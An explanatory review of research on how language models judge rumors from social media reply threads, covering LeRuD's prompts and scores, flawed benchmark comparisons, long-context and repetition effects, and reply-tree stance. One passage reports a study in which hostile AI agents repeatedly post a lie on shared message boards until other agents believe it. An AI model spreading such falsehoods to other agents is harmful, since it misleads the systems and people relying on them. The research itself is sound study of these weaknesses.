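LeRuD, a system by Liu and colleagues, relies on two instructions to GPT-3.5. The first tells the model to consider writing style and common sense. The second tells it to read the comments and "analyze whether there are any rebuttals or conflicts" before giving a verdict. The model can answer only "fake" or "real". It reads long threads in batches, in order of posting, and its answer after the last batch is the final verdict.

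The story that Samsung paid a fine in coins illustrates both instructions. The post claimed that 30 trucks carried 20 billion coins, worth a billion dollars. The first group of comments included "It's funny!", "Samsung has to count first!" and "Verification needed." GPT-3.5 called the payment impractical, found skepticism and humor in the comments, and answered "fake". In the second group, one user objected that the law forbids paying such a sum in cash, and another that no truck can carry 3,000 tons. The model mentioned both objections, interpreted the comment "Well done!" as probably sarcastic, and again answered "fake".

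The truck comment is the best evidence in the thread because anyone can check it. A billion dollars in 20 billion coins means five-cent coins. An American nickel weighs five grams, so 20 billion of them weigh 100,000 metric tons, or more than 3,300 tons per truck. The comment about cash gives no source. GPT-3.5 listed the truck comment as a concern about feasibility and the cash comment as one about legality, but didn't do the arithmetic that would have shown the truck comment to be right. The model also didn't need the comments to reach its verdict, since it had already called the story fake from its style and plausibility alone.

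A second example shows the effect of the conflict instruction more clearly. A true post reported a 47-vehicle pileup on an expressway in Shanxi, China, that killed three people and injured seven. Most comments were reactions such as "My god!" and "Drive carefully", though one commenter asked why nobody had closed the highway in such fog. Given a plain prompt to verify the news from these comments, GPT-3.5 answered "fake", citing a lack of concrete evidence. When prompted to look for rebuttals or conflicts, it found none and answered "real".

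The plain prompt fails because it tells GPT-3.5 to verify the post but gives it no way to answer that it couldn't. The comments don't prove the crash happened, so the model picks "fake", the closer of its two options to "not verified". Few true posts have proof in their comments, especially early on, so the model labels many of them fake. With the conflict instruction, a post instead counts as real unless someone disputes it. That gave the right answer for the pileup, but "unverified" would have been the best verdict on those comments alone. The same rule would accept a false crash report until someone disputed it.

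### What LeRuD scored

The table shows Liu and colleagues' results from early 2024, in percentages. Precision and recall are for the label "fake". LeRuD used no training examples, while the models it was compared with were trained on labeled threads from the same collections.

| System | Twitter accuracy | Twitter precision / recall | Weibo accuracy | Weibo precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
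| LeRuD | 94.0 | 91.6 / 94.9 | 98.1 | 97.3 / 98.5 |
| LeRuD without the style instruction | 92.6 | 91.1 / 94.0 | 96.9 | 96.4 / 97.5 |
| LeRuD without the conflict instruction | 91.4 | 85.3 / 95.9 | 93.4 | 87.8 / 99.0 |
| Best trained model on each dataset | 90.8 | 88.6 / 92.6 | 94.1 | 93.9 / 94.8 |

Without the conflict instruction, the model labeled too many real items "fake", as in the pileup example. Its precision and recall on Weibo imply that for every 100 fake items, it wrongly flagged about 14 real ones and missed 1.0 fakes. With the instruction, it wrongly flagged about three and missed 1.5. False alarms fell much more than missed fakes rose, so on this dataset the instruction did more than shift the model toward "real".

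It worked so well partly because the dataset includes comments made long after the original post. According to *Rumor Detection on Social Media with Bi-Directional Graph Convolutional Networks* (2020), which introduced a widely used graph neural network called Bi-GCN, the average Weibo thread covers 2,461 hours, or more than three months. The averages for the two Twitter collections are 56 and 35 days. In that time, many users will have seen a debunking and repeated it under the post. A model that finds these comments can read the verdict in them, much as the models in the PolitiFact study read it in a summary.

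Mu and colleagues trained a model on Weibo comments without the posts they answered, and it still reached 93.8% accuracy on newer threads, compared with 94.6% with the posts. Comments under false rumors often contained words such as "false" and "truth", while comments under non-rumors had more to do with daily life. (Mu and colleagues say the non-rumors came from mainstream media accounts, though other descriptions of the dataset mention ordinary threads.) A classifier can use the difference in comments without learning how to judge a claim that is still unresolved.

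Liu and colleagues also tested early detection by giving each system only the comments posted before a deadline. LeRuD beat the trained models at every deadline, and the researchers conclude that it doesn't need many comments. The early-detection test is a better test of a fresh rumor because it removes most of the later debunkings. But it doesn't separate the two instructions, so we can't tell how much of the early accuracy came from the comments and how much from style and plausibility.

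Besides the items that GPT-3.5 already knew, Liu and colleagues removed repeated posts, posts that were mainly opinion, and posts that raised what they call ethics issues, such as violence. They kept only false rumors and non-rumors from Twitter. This excluded true rumors, which can look just like false ones while they spread, and unverified rumors, for which neither "fake" nor "real" is a correct answer. LeRuD's 94.0% therefore measures how well it separates debunked stories from ordinary posts.

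### The re-test

A year later, Zeng and colleagues published lower scores for LeRuD on the same collections. They sorted all the claims by date and kept the newest 10% for testing. The table gives the percent accuracy of some of the systems they list.

| System | Twitter, four labels | Weibo, two labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, plain prompt | 58.8 | 75.7 |
| GPT-3.5, plain prompt | 63.3 | 82.3 |
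| GPT-3.5, told to think step by step | 65.9 | 83.9 |
| GPT-3.5 with ReAct | 76.5 | 86.6 |
| LeRuD (GPT-3.5) | 78.0 | 84.0 |
| BERT, trained on the text of posts | 77.0 | 80.2 |
| Bi-GCN, trained on threads | 88.3 | 92.6 |
| SBAG, trained on posts, users and their interactions | 94.2 | 95.7 |

ReAct is a general prompting method that alternates reasoning with actions, BERT is a small language model from 2018, and SBAG is the bot-aware model of Huang and colleagues. LeRuD, which had previously beaten the best trained models, trailed them by 16 points on Twitter and 12 on Weibo. It still did far better than a plain prompt on Twitter, but on Weibo the gain was under two points, and ReAct did better despite not being designed for rumors.

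The change from two labels to four probably explains much of the drop on Twitter. A random guess is right half as often, and the model has to judge more than whether a post is true. A true rumor and a non-rumor may both be accurate, so the model must also decide whether the information was in doubt when the post appeared. But LeRuD didn't do worst on those two labels, as it should have if this were the main difficulty. Its F1 scores on the four labels lie between 0.76 and 0.78.

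Both studies used two labels on Weibo, and LeRuD still lost 14 points. Chance can't explain a drop that large, because sampling error with about 417 test items is roughly 3.5 points either way.

Removing the items whose outcome GPT-3.5 had already learned can't explain it either, because those items should be easy, and removing them ought to have made the first test harder. The other removals are more plausible causes. A post that is mainly opinion has no clear truth value, and GPT-3.5 sometimes refuses to discuss violent material. A refusal would count as an error if such posts stayed in the test.

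The time-ordered split affects a zero-shot system only by determining which items are in the test, since the system learns nothing from the older items. The newest Weibo threads might be harder, but all of them predate GPT-3.5 by years. The two teams may also have used different releases of GPT-3.5, and a re-implementation can differ from the original in its prompts or in how it divides the comments. Neither paper separates these causes, so the drop on Weibo remains unexplained.

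### Where the trained models' scores come from

The scores of the trained models need as much scrutiny as LeRuD's. Huang and colleagues reported accuracies of 93.8% and 94.6% for SBAG on the two Twitter collections, which average to 94.2%, exactly the figure in the re-test. The averages for all four labels also match to the last digit, as does the Weibo accuracy of 95.7%. Bi-GCN's published Twitter scores, 88.6% and 88.0%, average to the re-test's 88.3%. Its Weibo scores in the re-test match, to four decimal places, those in the LeRuD paper, which used a filtered version of the dataset.

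Zeng and colleagues appear to have taken these numbers from earlier papers, because fresh runs on a new test set would be very unlikely to reproduce all of them. If so, the table compares language models tested on the newest 10% of claims with graph models tested on other selections, which were random for Bi-GCN.

Choosing test posts at random gives a trained model a large advantage, because people post the same rumor many times within days. In *It's about Time*, Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023) found that with random selection, 23% of the test posts in the first Twitter collection and about 30% in the second were nearly identical to a training post. BERT classified 60 of these 61 posts correctly. For example, a tweet mourning the driver who died with the actor Paul Walker had six near-copies in the training set and four in the test set. When the team trained on older posts and tested on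 newer ones, almost no near-copies remained, and BERT's macro-F1 on the first collection, which has two labels, fell from 0.88 to 0.53.

Graph models suffer too, even though they have the replies. In their later study, Mu and colleagues trained Bi-GCN both ways.

| Bi-GCN accuracy | Random split | Trained on older posts, tested on newer |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter15, four labels | 83.8% | 41.5% |
| Twitter16, four labels | 85.4% | 48.9% |
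| Weibo, two labels | 89.2% | 84.3% |

On the Twitter collections, a graph model tested on new rumors may therefore do much worse than LeRuD's 78.0%. On Weibo the two would score about the same. These comparisons are rough, because the test sets differ and the time-ordered study didn't include SBAG. Zeng and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-3.5 may already know how some of the Twitter rumors turned out, which would give it an advantage. Still, their table doesn't show that language models trail trained ones by 12 to 16 points on new rumors. A fair test would run both kinds of system on the same recent threads, whose outcomes neither could have learned.

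*LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction* (2026) describes a system that uses scores for chains of replies to choose which replies to connect to an extra node, which stands for the rumor's state. The system then predicts whether the original post should link to that node.

### How models weigh the voices in a thread

GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and newer models reason much better about a single message. Weighing several messages against each other is a separate skill. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested six models on it, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, using invented workplace threads. In each thread, four sources estimated the same quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps, and the model had to settle on one number. The task resembles judging a rumor from its replies in one respect, since the model must decide how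 far to trust a message that contradicts the others. But the threads don't contain rumors, and their sources have stated roles, which most strangers on social media lack.

The researchers varied how one source, an analyst, presented an estimate. Sometimes the analyst only stated a number. In other threads the analyst also described a plausible method, with either valid or impossible statistics. They measured the analyst's influence as

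influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

so 0 means that the model followed the others and 1 that it followed the analyst. In one thread, the others put customer retention at about 82% and the analyst at 49%. An estimate of 60% would give an influence of (60 − 82)/(49 − 82), or 0.67.

The analyst in that thread reported a 95% confidence interval from 48.97% to 49.03%. For a sample of 2,400, the normal width is about four percentage points, so an interval only 0.06 points wide is impossible. When the researchers showed six models the analyst's message by itself and asked for a statistical review, all of them caught this error at least 95% of the time. The models did worse on subtler errors in the other two subjects, advertising and public health, and they found fault with every valid message.

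The errors hardly mattered in the thread. The table shows the analyst's average influence across the three subjects when all the others disagreed. The last two columns show the results when the prompt also told the model to check whether each source's statistics were consistent.

| Model | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Valid, told to check | Impossible, told to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
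| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A bare number had almost no influence, and neither did technical jargon from the wrong field. The models discount some kinds of bad argument, but they give weight to a message that reads like competent analysis and don't check its figures. Some were influenced even when their reasoning identified the problem. In the retention thread, Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning flagged the interval as suspicious, but the model still gave the analyst significant weight and planned an estimate of 52 to 55%, an influence of more than 0.8.

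If rumor threads work the same way, a hoaxer could gain influence by writing in a professional tone and inventing measurements. A real witness who writes only "I'm on the bridge and it's open" might count for little against several replies that repeat the rumor. Pradhan and Goley found that presentation mattered most when no other analyst agreed and very little when most of the others did. Part of that difference arises because their measure is less sensitive when sources agree, but their analysis of Qwen's internal activity supported this finding. In a rumor thread, judgment also matters most for a lone reply, because the first person to expose a hoax often has no support yet.

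Pradhan and Goley conclude that instructions produce general skepticism, which fits most of the models. In Sonnet, the instruction to check reduced the influence of valid statistics about as much as that of impossible ones. But in Opus, it cut the influence of impossible statistics by 0.24 and that of valid ones by only 0.05, so at least one model could use its ability to spot the error inside a thread when the prompt asked it to.

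## How the length of the input affects the verdict

Suppose the post about the Harbor Bridge gets 2,000 replies instead of five. The report that police are turning cars back at the east ramp is still in the thread, but a language model may now miss it or give it too little weight.

One possible reason is that the thread doesn't fit in the model's context window, the largest amount of text it can take in at once, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). Whoever builds the prompt then has to leave out part of the thread, and that part may include the police report. Even if the whole thread fits, the model may miss one useful reply among hundreds of jokes and good wishes. The reply's position may also matter, since many models use text near the beginning or end of a prompt better than text in the middle. Long threads also repeat the same claims, and the model may count each repetition as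 new evidence.

All four problems show up as wrong answers on long threads, but they have different remedies. A larger context window helps only with missing text. It doesn't fix repetition, and it lets in more irrelevant replies.

### GPT-3.5 on large threads

Liu et al. and Zeng et al. both grouped the Twitter and Weibo threads by number of comments and compared GPT-3.5's accuracy across the groups. Liu et al. used their style and conflict instructions and put all the comments in one prompt, while Zeng et al. used a plain prompt. In both experiments, accuracy fell sharply in the largest threads. Liu et al. judged that the model could easily handle up to 100 comments, and Zeng et al. found that it did best with a moderate number and worse with very few or very many. Both teams concluded that too much redundant text impairs the model's reasoning.

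The experiments don't establish how the length of the input affects the verdict, because the model never saw all of the largest threads. When a thread exceeded the context window, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a random sample of the comments, and Zeng and colleagues truncated the input. If the window has room for 400 of 2,000 comments, a random sample has a 20% chance of including any particular comment. If five comments contain the same decisive debunking, the chance of including at least one is about 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Cutting off the end of the thread could be more likely to miss the debunking, since debunkings tend to come late.

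Heavily discussed rumors may also be more contentious than obscure ones, or more often false, and either difference could change the accuracy even if length had no effect. Giving the model the same thread at several lengths would better isolate the effect of length.

Another result from Liu and colleagues partly answers this objection. When GPT-3.5 read the comments in batches of 100, its accuracy rose with the size of the thread, so the largest threads can't simply have been harder to judge. In the re-test by Zeng and colleagues, accuracy with batches held steady as threads grew. But batching also let the model read comments that the single prompt had left out, so comparing the two methods can't distinguish the harm of missing text from the harm of too much text.

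Truncation matters much less now that leading models accept up to a million tokens. At 20 tokens per comment, the average Weibo thread of 816 comments takes about 16,000 tokens. Only the largest threads, such as the one with 59,318 comments, would still exceed the limit.

### The same evidence at eleven positions

Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) avoided both confounds in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* by keeping each claim and its evidence the same and changing only the amount of irrelevant text and the position of the evidence within it.

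The claims came from three collections that pair claims with evidence sentences, mostly from Wikipedia: about 4,000 from HOVER, 4,000 from FEVEROUS and 907 from ClimateFEVER, which covers climate change. Five open models had to label each claim as supported or refuted, with no option to abstain. Each model judged the claims first alone, then with only the evidence added. The table shows the models' accuracy in both conditions.

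| Model | HOVER, claim only / with evidence | FEVEROUS, claim only / with evidence | ClimateFEVER, claim only / with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 / 0.61 | 0.62 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.53 / 0.63 | 0.62 / 0.82 | 0.75 / 0.79 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.61 / 0.63 | 0.61 / 0.81 | 0.79 / 0.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.64 / 0.82 | 0.82 / 0.85 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.58 / 0.63 | 0.62 / 0.82 | 0.83 / 0.84 |

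The evidence helped most on FEVEROUS, where it added 14 to 20 points. It added at most eight points on ClimateFEVER, because the models could already judge most of those claims from what they had learned in training.

The researchers then placed the evidence as a single block inside text from the Wikipedia article on llamas. They made inputs of 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens and put the block at eleven depths, from the beginning (0%) to the end (100%). All the inputs fit in the models' context windows, so truncation did not affect the results.

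On average, accuracy declined as the input grew, and it was higher when the evidence was near the start or end of the input than when it was in between. Some individual losses were large, which the averages don't show. Here are the highest and lowest accuracies of Llama-3.1-70B on FEVEROUS at each evidence depth, across the four input lengths.

| Evidence depth | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
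|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best length | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Worst length | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.79 |

When the evidence appeared 70% of the way through the input, the model scored 0.83 with 2,048 tokens and 0.64 with 8,192. The claims and evidence were the same, and the longer input only added about 6,000 tokens of text about llamas. The model scored 0.62 without evidence and 0.82 with the evidence alone, so the longer input removed 18 of the 20 points gained from the evidence. With 4,000 claims, sampling error is under one point.

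The pattern is irregular, though. Performance was lowest at 70% depth, not in the exact middle, and at that depth it fell more with 8,192 tokens than with 16,384. Both Qwen3 models did worst at 4,096 tokens and partly recovered at 8,192.

On ClimateFEVER, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.44 with the evidence at 80% depth in 8,192 tokens, far below the 0.83 it reached on the claim alone. Failing to find the evidence can't explain this drop, because a model that ignored all the added text would still have scored 0.83. The added text must have affected the verdict in some other way, perhaps by pushing the models toward one label. Qwen3-8B fell as low as 0.33 at the same depth, which is close to what a model would score by always choosing the rarer label, since the paper's recall figures imply that this label applies to about 28% of the claims. Bernardelle and colleagues don't break these errors down by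 label, so this explanation is a guess. The models also couldn't answer "not enough information" when they found nothing relevant, which may have contributed.

Qwen3-32B was the most stable of the five models. On FEVEROUS, it scored between 0.70 and 0.84 at every length and depth, above its claim-only score of 0.64. Bernardelle and colleagues write that evidence improved its accuracy on average wherever they placed it. But with the evidence at 80% depth, its best scores on HOVER and ClimateFEVER were 0.57 and 0.77, below its claim-only scores of 0.64 and 0.82. It still did better overall than a model more than twice its size, so size alone doesn't determine how well a model handles length.

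### What text about llamas can't show

The llama article is unrelated to the claims, which isolates length and position well but makes the experiment a poor imitation of a reply thread. A model can discard a paragraph on llama wool by its topic alone, but a reply such as "I just drove over the bridge, it's open" is on topic and may be a lie. To reject it, the model has to compare it with the other replies and work out which is more credible. Bernardelle and colleagues leave noisy and partly relevant evidence to future work.

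Irrelevant text can also affect the verdict. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) tested whether text on other subjects changes how often models accept claims about wind energy. The added text neither stated the false claims nor offered evidence for them, yet all five models accepted those claims more often after reading it, by about 4 to 27 points depending on the claim. Acceptance of false claims rose 14 points more than acceptance of true ones, although the true ones started at about 89% and had less room to rise. A similar effect might explain the odd ClimateFEVER scores. However, *GraphNIAH* (2026), which asks questions about networks of linked items hidden in long inputs, found no clear difference between fillers such as essays, computer code and Wikipedia text.

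### Newer models and scattered evidence

The best models have become much better at finding one passage hidden in a long input. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on a test of finding information in a million tokens, while the earlier Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*. But the position of evidence in the input still affects how much models use it. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model built to choose among fixed options. All three used evidence least when it was near the middle, even in inputs of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens.

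Judging a rumor often requires more than one passage. In the bridge thread, "Wrong, look at the railings" is useful only when read with the message it answers, which doubts the photo. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can combine separate passages by placing two facts at random among thousands of unrelated sentences and asking a question that required both. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of the questions correctly at every length up to a million characters, or roughly 200,000 tokens.

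A second test used book text, with questions that shared fewer words with the evidence, and asked the models to cite the lines they relied on. GPT-5 cited the first relevant line 95% of the time and the second 99%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited them only 65% and 21% of the time. Sonnet may have cited the second line so rarely because it contained general knowledge that the model could supply itself, not because the model overlooked it. Banerjee and colleagues therefore also tried a version in which the second line contradicted general knowledge. Accuracy fell from 79% to 72% for the open model GLM-5.2 and from 28% to 8% for the weaker GPT-OSS-120B. Rumor verification can pose the same problem, because a reply may report that something a model learned in training is no longer true.

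Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, measured how far the evidence is spread through an input. For an input of *L* tokens, let *S* be the number of tokens of evidence and *H* the distance from the start of the first piece of evidence to the end of the last. Then

dispersion = (*H* − *S*) / (*L* − *S*)

which is the share of the irrelevant text that lies between pieces of evidence. Suppose a thread has 10,000 tokens, with the doubt about the photo at tokens 501 to 520 and the answer to it at tokens 7,501 to 7,520. Then *S* is 40 and *H* is 7,020, so the dispersion is 6,980/9,960, or 0.70. If the answer came directly after the doubt, the dispersion would be zero.

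Qin and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two Qwen models 6,550 questions with inputs of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. To measure the effect of length, they compared inputs at the 25th and 75th percentiles of length within each kind of task. The predicted score was 1.1 points lower for the longer inputs when the evidence was close together and 2.0 points lower when it was scattered. They call the decline with scattered evidence sharp, which overstates a two-point difference. Because they compared different questions rather than the same question at different lengths, the results show only an association between length and score.

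In other tests of combining evidence, the effect of input length varied. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) reports that 11 models lost an average of 23.9 points between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens. The drop was largest on questions that required combining several documents, where Qwen3 Coder fell from 93% to 61%. In *GraphNIAH*, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Luna stayed between 38% and 44% from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%, but the drop was not statistically significant. *WildTrace* (2026) found that the leading models declined gradually as documents grew longer.

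Some of this disagreement reflects differences between models. *You don't need long context* (2026) compared pasting whole documents into the prompt with letting the model read only the parts relevant to the task. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 65% of the questions correctly with the whole documents and 84% with selective reading. GPT-5.6 Sol did almost as well with the whole documents (82%) as with selective reading (83%). The models worked in several steps when reading selectively, and this extra work may account for some of Opus's gain.

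Accuracy on long inputs also depends on how hard the question is. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did well on easy questions about 128,000-token inputs, but their scores fell sharply as the questions became harder at the same length. Most rumor threads are far shorter than that, so for current models a thread's length is probably a smaller problem than what the replies contain.

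### Repetition

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) separates the effect of repetition from that of length. The study used false claims about invented people, so no model could have prior information about them. Each claim appeared in one or more news reports from invented outlets, and the models had to answer "true" or "false". The table shows the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

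| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies among seven unrelated reports | Ten copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, labeled as one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| phi4 14B | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

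When phi4 saw three copies of the same text instead of one, it accepted most of the claims it had rejected. Adding seven unrelated reports to the three copies made the prompt about as long as one with ten copies, but phi4 accepted the claims just as often as with the three copies alone. So repetition, not length, changed phi4's verdicts. Extra length made Llama less likely to accept the claims. Both models also accepted claims less often with ten copies than with three, which Metales and colleagues could not explain by length.

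Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted more claims after three copies of a report than after one. That difference could be chance, but the model accepted every claim that appeared in three different wordings. This is worrying for reply threads, where people usually retell a rumor in their own words. When the model could also answer "unsure", it still accepted 11% of the claims after one report, 59% after three copies and all of them after three wordings.

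With a note that the three copies came from one wire story, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims. It also accepted none of the true claims about invented people, so the note seems to have worked as a warning rather than as information about the number of sources. The note had little effect on the two smaller models.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, found that repeating a claim in the prompt can lead a model to favor it, even without extra supporters. They gave 13 open models two conflicting facts about an invented person or thing, one from a government agency and one from a social media user. The models generally favored the agency, but they switched to the user when the prompt showed that user's statement twice. They stayed with the agency when the prompt named two users above a single copy of the statement, although it would be reasonable to give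 more weight to a claim that several independent people support. Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard mere repeats reduced the effect of repetition but usually didn't remove it.

These experiments use short prompts and invented facts. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) tests something closer to a thread full of on-topic but false replies. AI agents arranged meetings through shared message boards, while hostile agents kept posting that one participant was traveling all week. In 220 cases where an agent had accepted this lie, the researchers asked the agent again whether the person was traveling.

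| Messages the agent saw | False answers |
|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 58% |
| The conversation without the single most influential message | 50% |
| The conversation without the messages that supported the lie | 2% |
| The conversation without equally many random messages | 41% |

Removing one message barely helped, because other messages still repeated the lie. Removing messages at random lowered the rate of false answers by 17 points, compared with 56 for the targeted removals. The 17 points are a rough estimate of how much a shorter conversation helps by itself, though some of that drop probably occurred because the randomly removed messages included some that contained the lie. The researchers chose cases in which the lie had already worked, so the 58% doesn't measure how often agents would believe such a lie in general.

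### Long conversations

The text before a question can also be a conversation with the model, as when someone discusses a rumor with a chatbot for half an hour and then asks whether it is true. In *Is Length Really A Liability?*, Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026) asked three small open models 999 yes-or-no questions, either immediately or as the last turn of a conversation of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns. The models could also answer "I don't know". The earlier turns were procedural remarks, questions on related topics, vague questions about made-up terms, or attempts to steer the model toward the wrong answer.

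Longer conversations mostly improved accuracy or made no difference. As conversations grew longer, Phi-4-mini became more accurate in all four kinds, including the misleading one, and more often answered "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, the most accurate of the three models without a preceding conversation. As the misleading conversations grew longer, it gave more wrong answers and answered "I don't know" less often.

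## How reply structure affects what the model understands

A model can read every reply in the Harbor Bridge thread and still misjudge the rumor if it mistakes which message a reply answers. In the flattened thread, for example, it could misidentify the message that "Wrong, look at the railings" answers.

A reader also has to work out which claim each branch is about. The first post claims that a cable has snapped and that the bridge is closed. The branch about the photo mostly concerns the cable, while the report about police at the east ramp concerns the closure. Even if the photo turns out to be from 2019, the bridge may still be closed.

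Users can also change their position. Suppose the person who wrote "That photo is from 2019" later adds "Sorry, I was thinking of another bridge." The second message withdraws the thread's only denial, but a program that counts messages would still count that denial.

Finally, ten objections may rest on ten separate observations or on one, and the reply tree can help distinguish the two cases. Ten replies that say "yes, 2019" under the photo comment are more likely to be repeats than ten replies to the first post that each include a different picture of open lanes. The tree isn't conclusive, though, because users in separate branches may have read the same article.

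Even a single message and its reply can be ambiguous. *MMDS-Bench* (2026), a test of stance in social media replies, labels sarcasm and rhetorical questions as disagreement when they signal opposition, and reserves the label "query" for sincere questions. "Is this confirmed?" is a query if a worried commuter writes it, but a disagreement if the writer thinks the post is a hoax. Because the same words can fit either label, the test also has a label for replies with several equally reasonable readings.

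### Following stance up the tree

One way to use the reply tree is to judge each reply only against the message it answers, then combine the judgments along the path to the original post. *TruthStance* (Ameen, Brown and colleagues, 2026) does this for conversations on the American platform Truth Social. In one example, a comment seems to support the original post when read alone, but the reply in between shows that it opposes the post.

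In effect, a reply's stance toward the first post is the product of the stances along the reply path between them, with agreement counted as +1 and disagreement as −1. The reply "Wrong, look at the railings" disagrees with a message that disagrees with the claim, so its stance is (−1) × (−1) = +1, or support.

Ameen and colleagues tried three language models, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched human labels on 83.6% of single links. Errors accumulate over a path. If each link has an 83.6% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the model gets all three links of a three-link path right only 58% of the time (0.836³). The final stance is right a little more often because two errors sometimes cancel. Ameen and colleagues did not check whole paths against human labels.

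The rule also counts anyone who rejects a denial as accepting the claim. But a user who answers the photo comment with "No, it's from 2021" rejects both the denial and the claim.

Neutral replies are a bigger problem. If a reply takes no side, the stance of every message below it toward the first post is undefined, and Ameen and colleagues leave those messages out of that analysis. In the bridge thread, "Is this confirmed?" takes no side, so the rule would discard the eyewitness report under it, the best evidence in the thread. In their data, 16% of direct replies were neutral, compared with 79% of comments six or more levels down.

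They also followed users who commented at least five times in one conversation. Those who started out supporting the post often drifted to neutral, while opponents mostly stayed opposed. Some of this drift may only reflect a change of subject. In *USDC*, Marreddy, Oota and colleagues collected 764 long Reddit threads to study such shifts, because earlier datasets treated each post as independent.

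Small trained models also perform poorly at identifying stance in conversations. Ding, He and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection*, labeled Weibo conversations as for, against or neutral toward 280 topics and claims. Human annotators agreed closely, but the best of the trained models reached a macro-F1 of only 0.44 on topics and claims absent from its training data.

### A test on complete discussions

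*LongSocialBench* tests whether language models can recover this kind of information from a whole discussion. It uses 43 discussions from the technology forum Hacker News, 21 from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, and 30 from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The average discussion has 662 messages, and the median length is 73,000 tokens. Every discussion fit in every model's context window.

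The models received the full text with its reply links and answered 1,462 questions, each with four options. Twenty contributors wrote the questions. A second contributor answered each question without seeing the answer key, and a third reviewed any disagreement. This process removed 91 of the 1,553 candidate questions.

The 18 models averaged 43.9% when given the full discussion, compared with 25% for random guessing. The best result was 63.0%, from Claude Opus 4.7 with a prompt that told it to rule out wrong options before answering. Five human readers who were new to the test averaged 72.4%. People also lose their place in deeply nested discussions, and *Needling Through the Threads* (2025) describes this problem for Reddit moderators.

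The gap between 63.0% and 72.4% is less certain than it looks, because the human readers answered only 150 of the questions. On repeated samples of 150 with the same mix of questions, Opus averaged 65.4%, with a 95% interval from 59.7% to 71.8%. These figures somewhat favor the model, because they use whichever prompt or retrieval method did best on each sample. But people can do better than 72.4%, since the contributors who trained on the guidelines and checked the questions matched the answer key on 91% of the candidates.

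The researchers sorted the questions into six kinds. The table gives percent accuracy with the full discussion.

| What the question asks | Average of 18 models | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7, told to think step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one comment is doing in its context | 59.8 | 74.5 | 79.4 |
| How a reply relates to the comment it answers | 50.7 | 65.2 | 71.9 |
| How a group of replies divides | 40.8 | 49.1 | 53.1 |
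| Where an exchange changes direction | 43.0 | 67.0 | 70.8 |
| How one participant behaves across comments | 42.7 | 54.1 | 65.6 |
| How behavior differs between branches | 38.6 | 50.0 | 59.3 |

On average, accuracy fell by 21 points between questions about a single comment and questions that compare branches. Opus did not follow this pattern exactly: it was better at finding turning points than at relating a reply to its parent, and it did worst on questions about how a group of replies divides. The published scores imply that 687 of the 1,462 questions, nearly half, are of this last kind, so they strongly affect every model's total score.

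Telling models to think step by step helped some and harmed others. GLM-5 gained 11.8 points overall, while Qwen3-32B lost 10.4. The average gain was only 1.1 points.

### Ten replies about a billboard

One question comes from a Hacker News discussion of Tahoe, a redesign of Apple's macOS. A commenter proposes crowdfunding a billboard in Cupertino, Apple's home city, to criticize the redesign. The question is how the direct replies split among endorsing the idea, pushing back and changing the subject.

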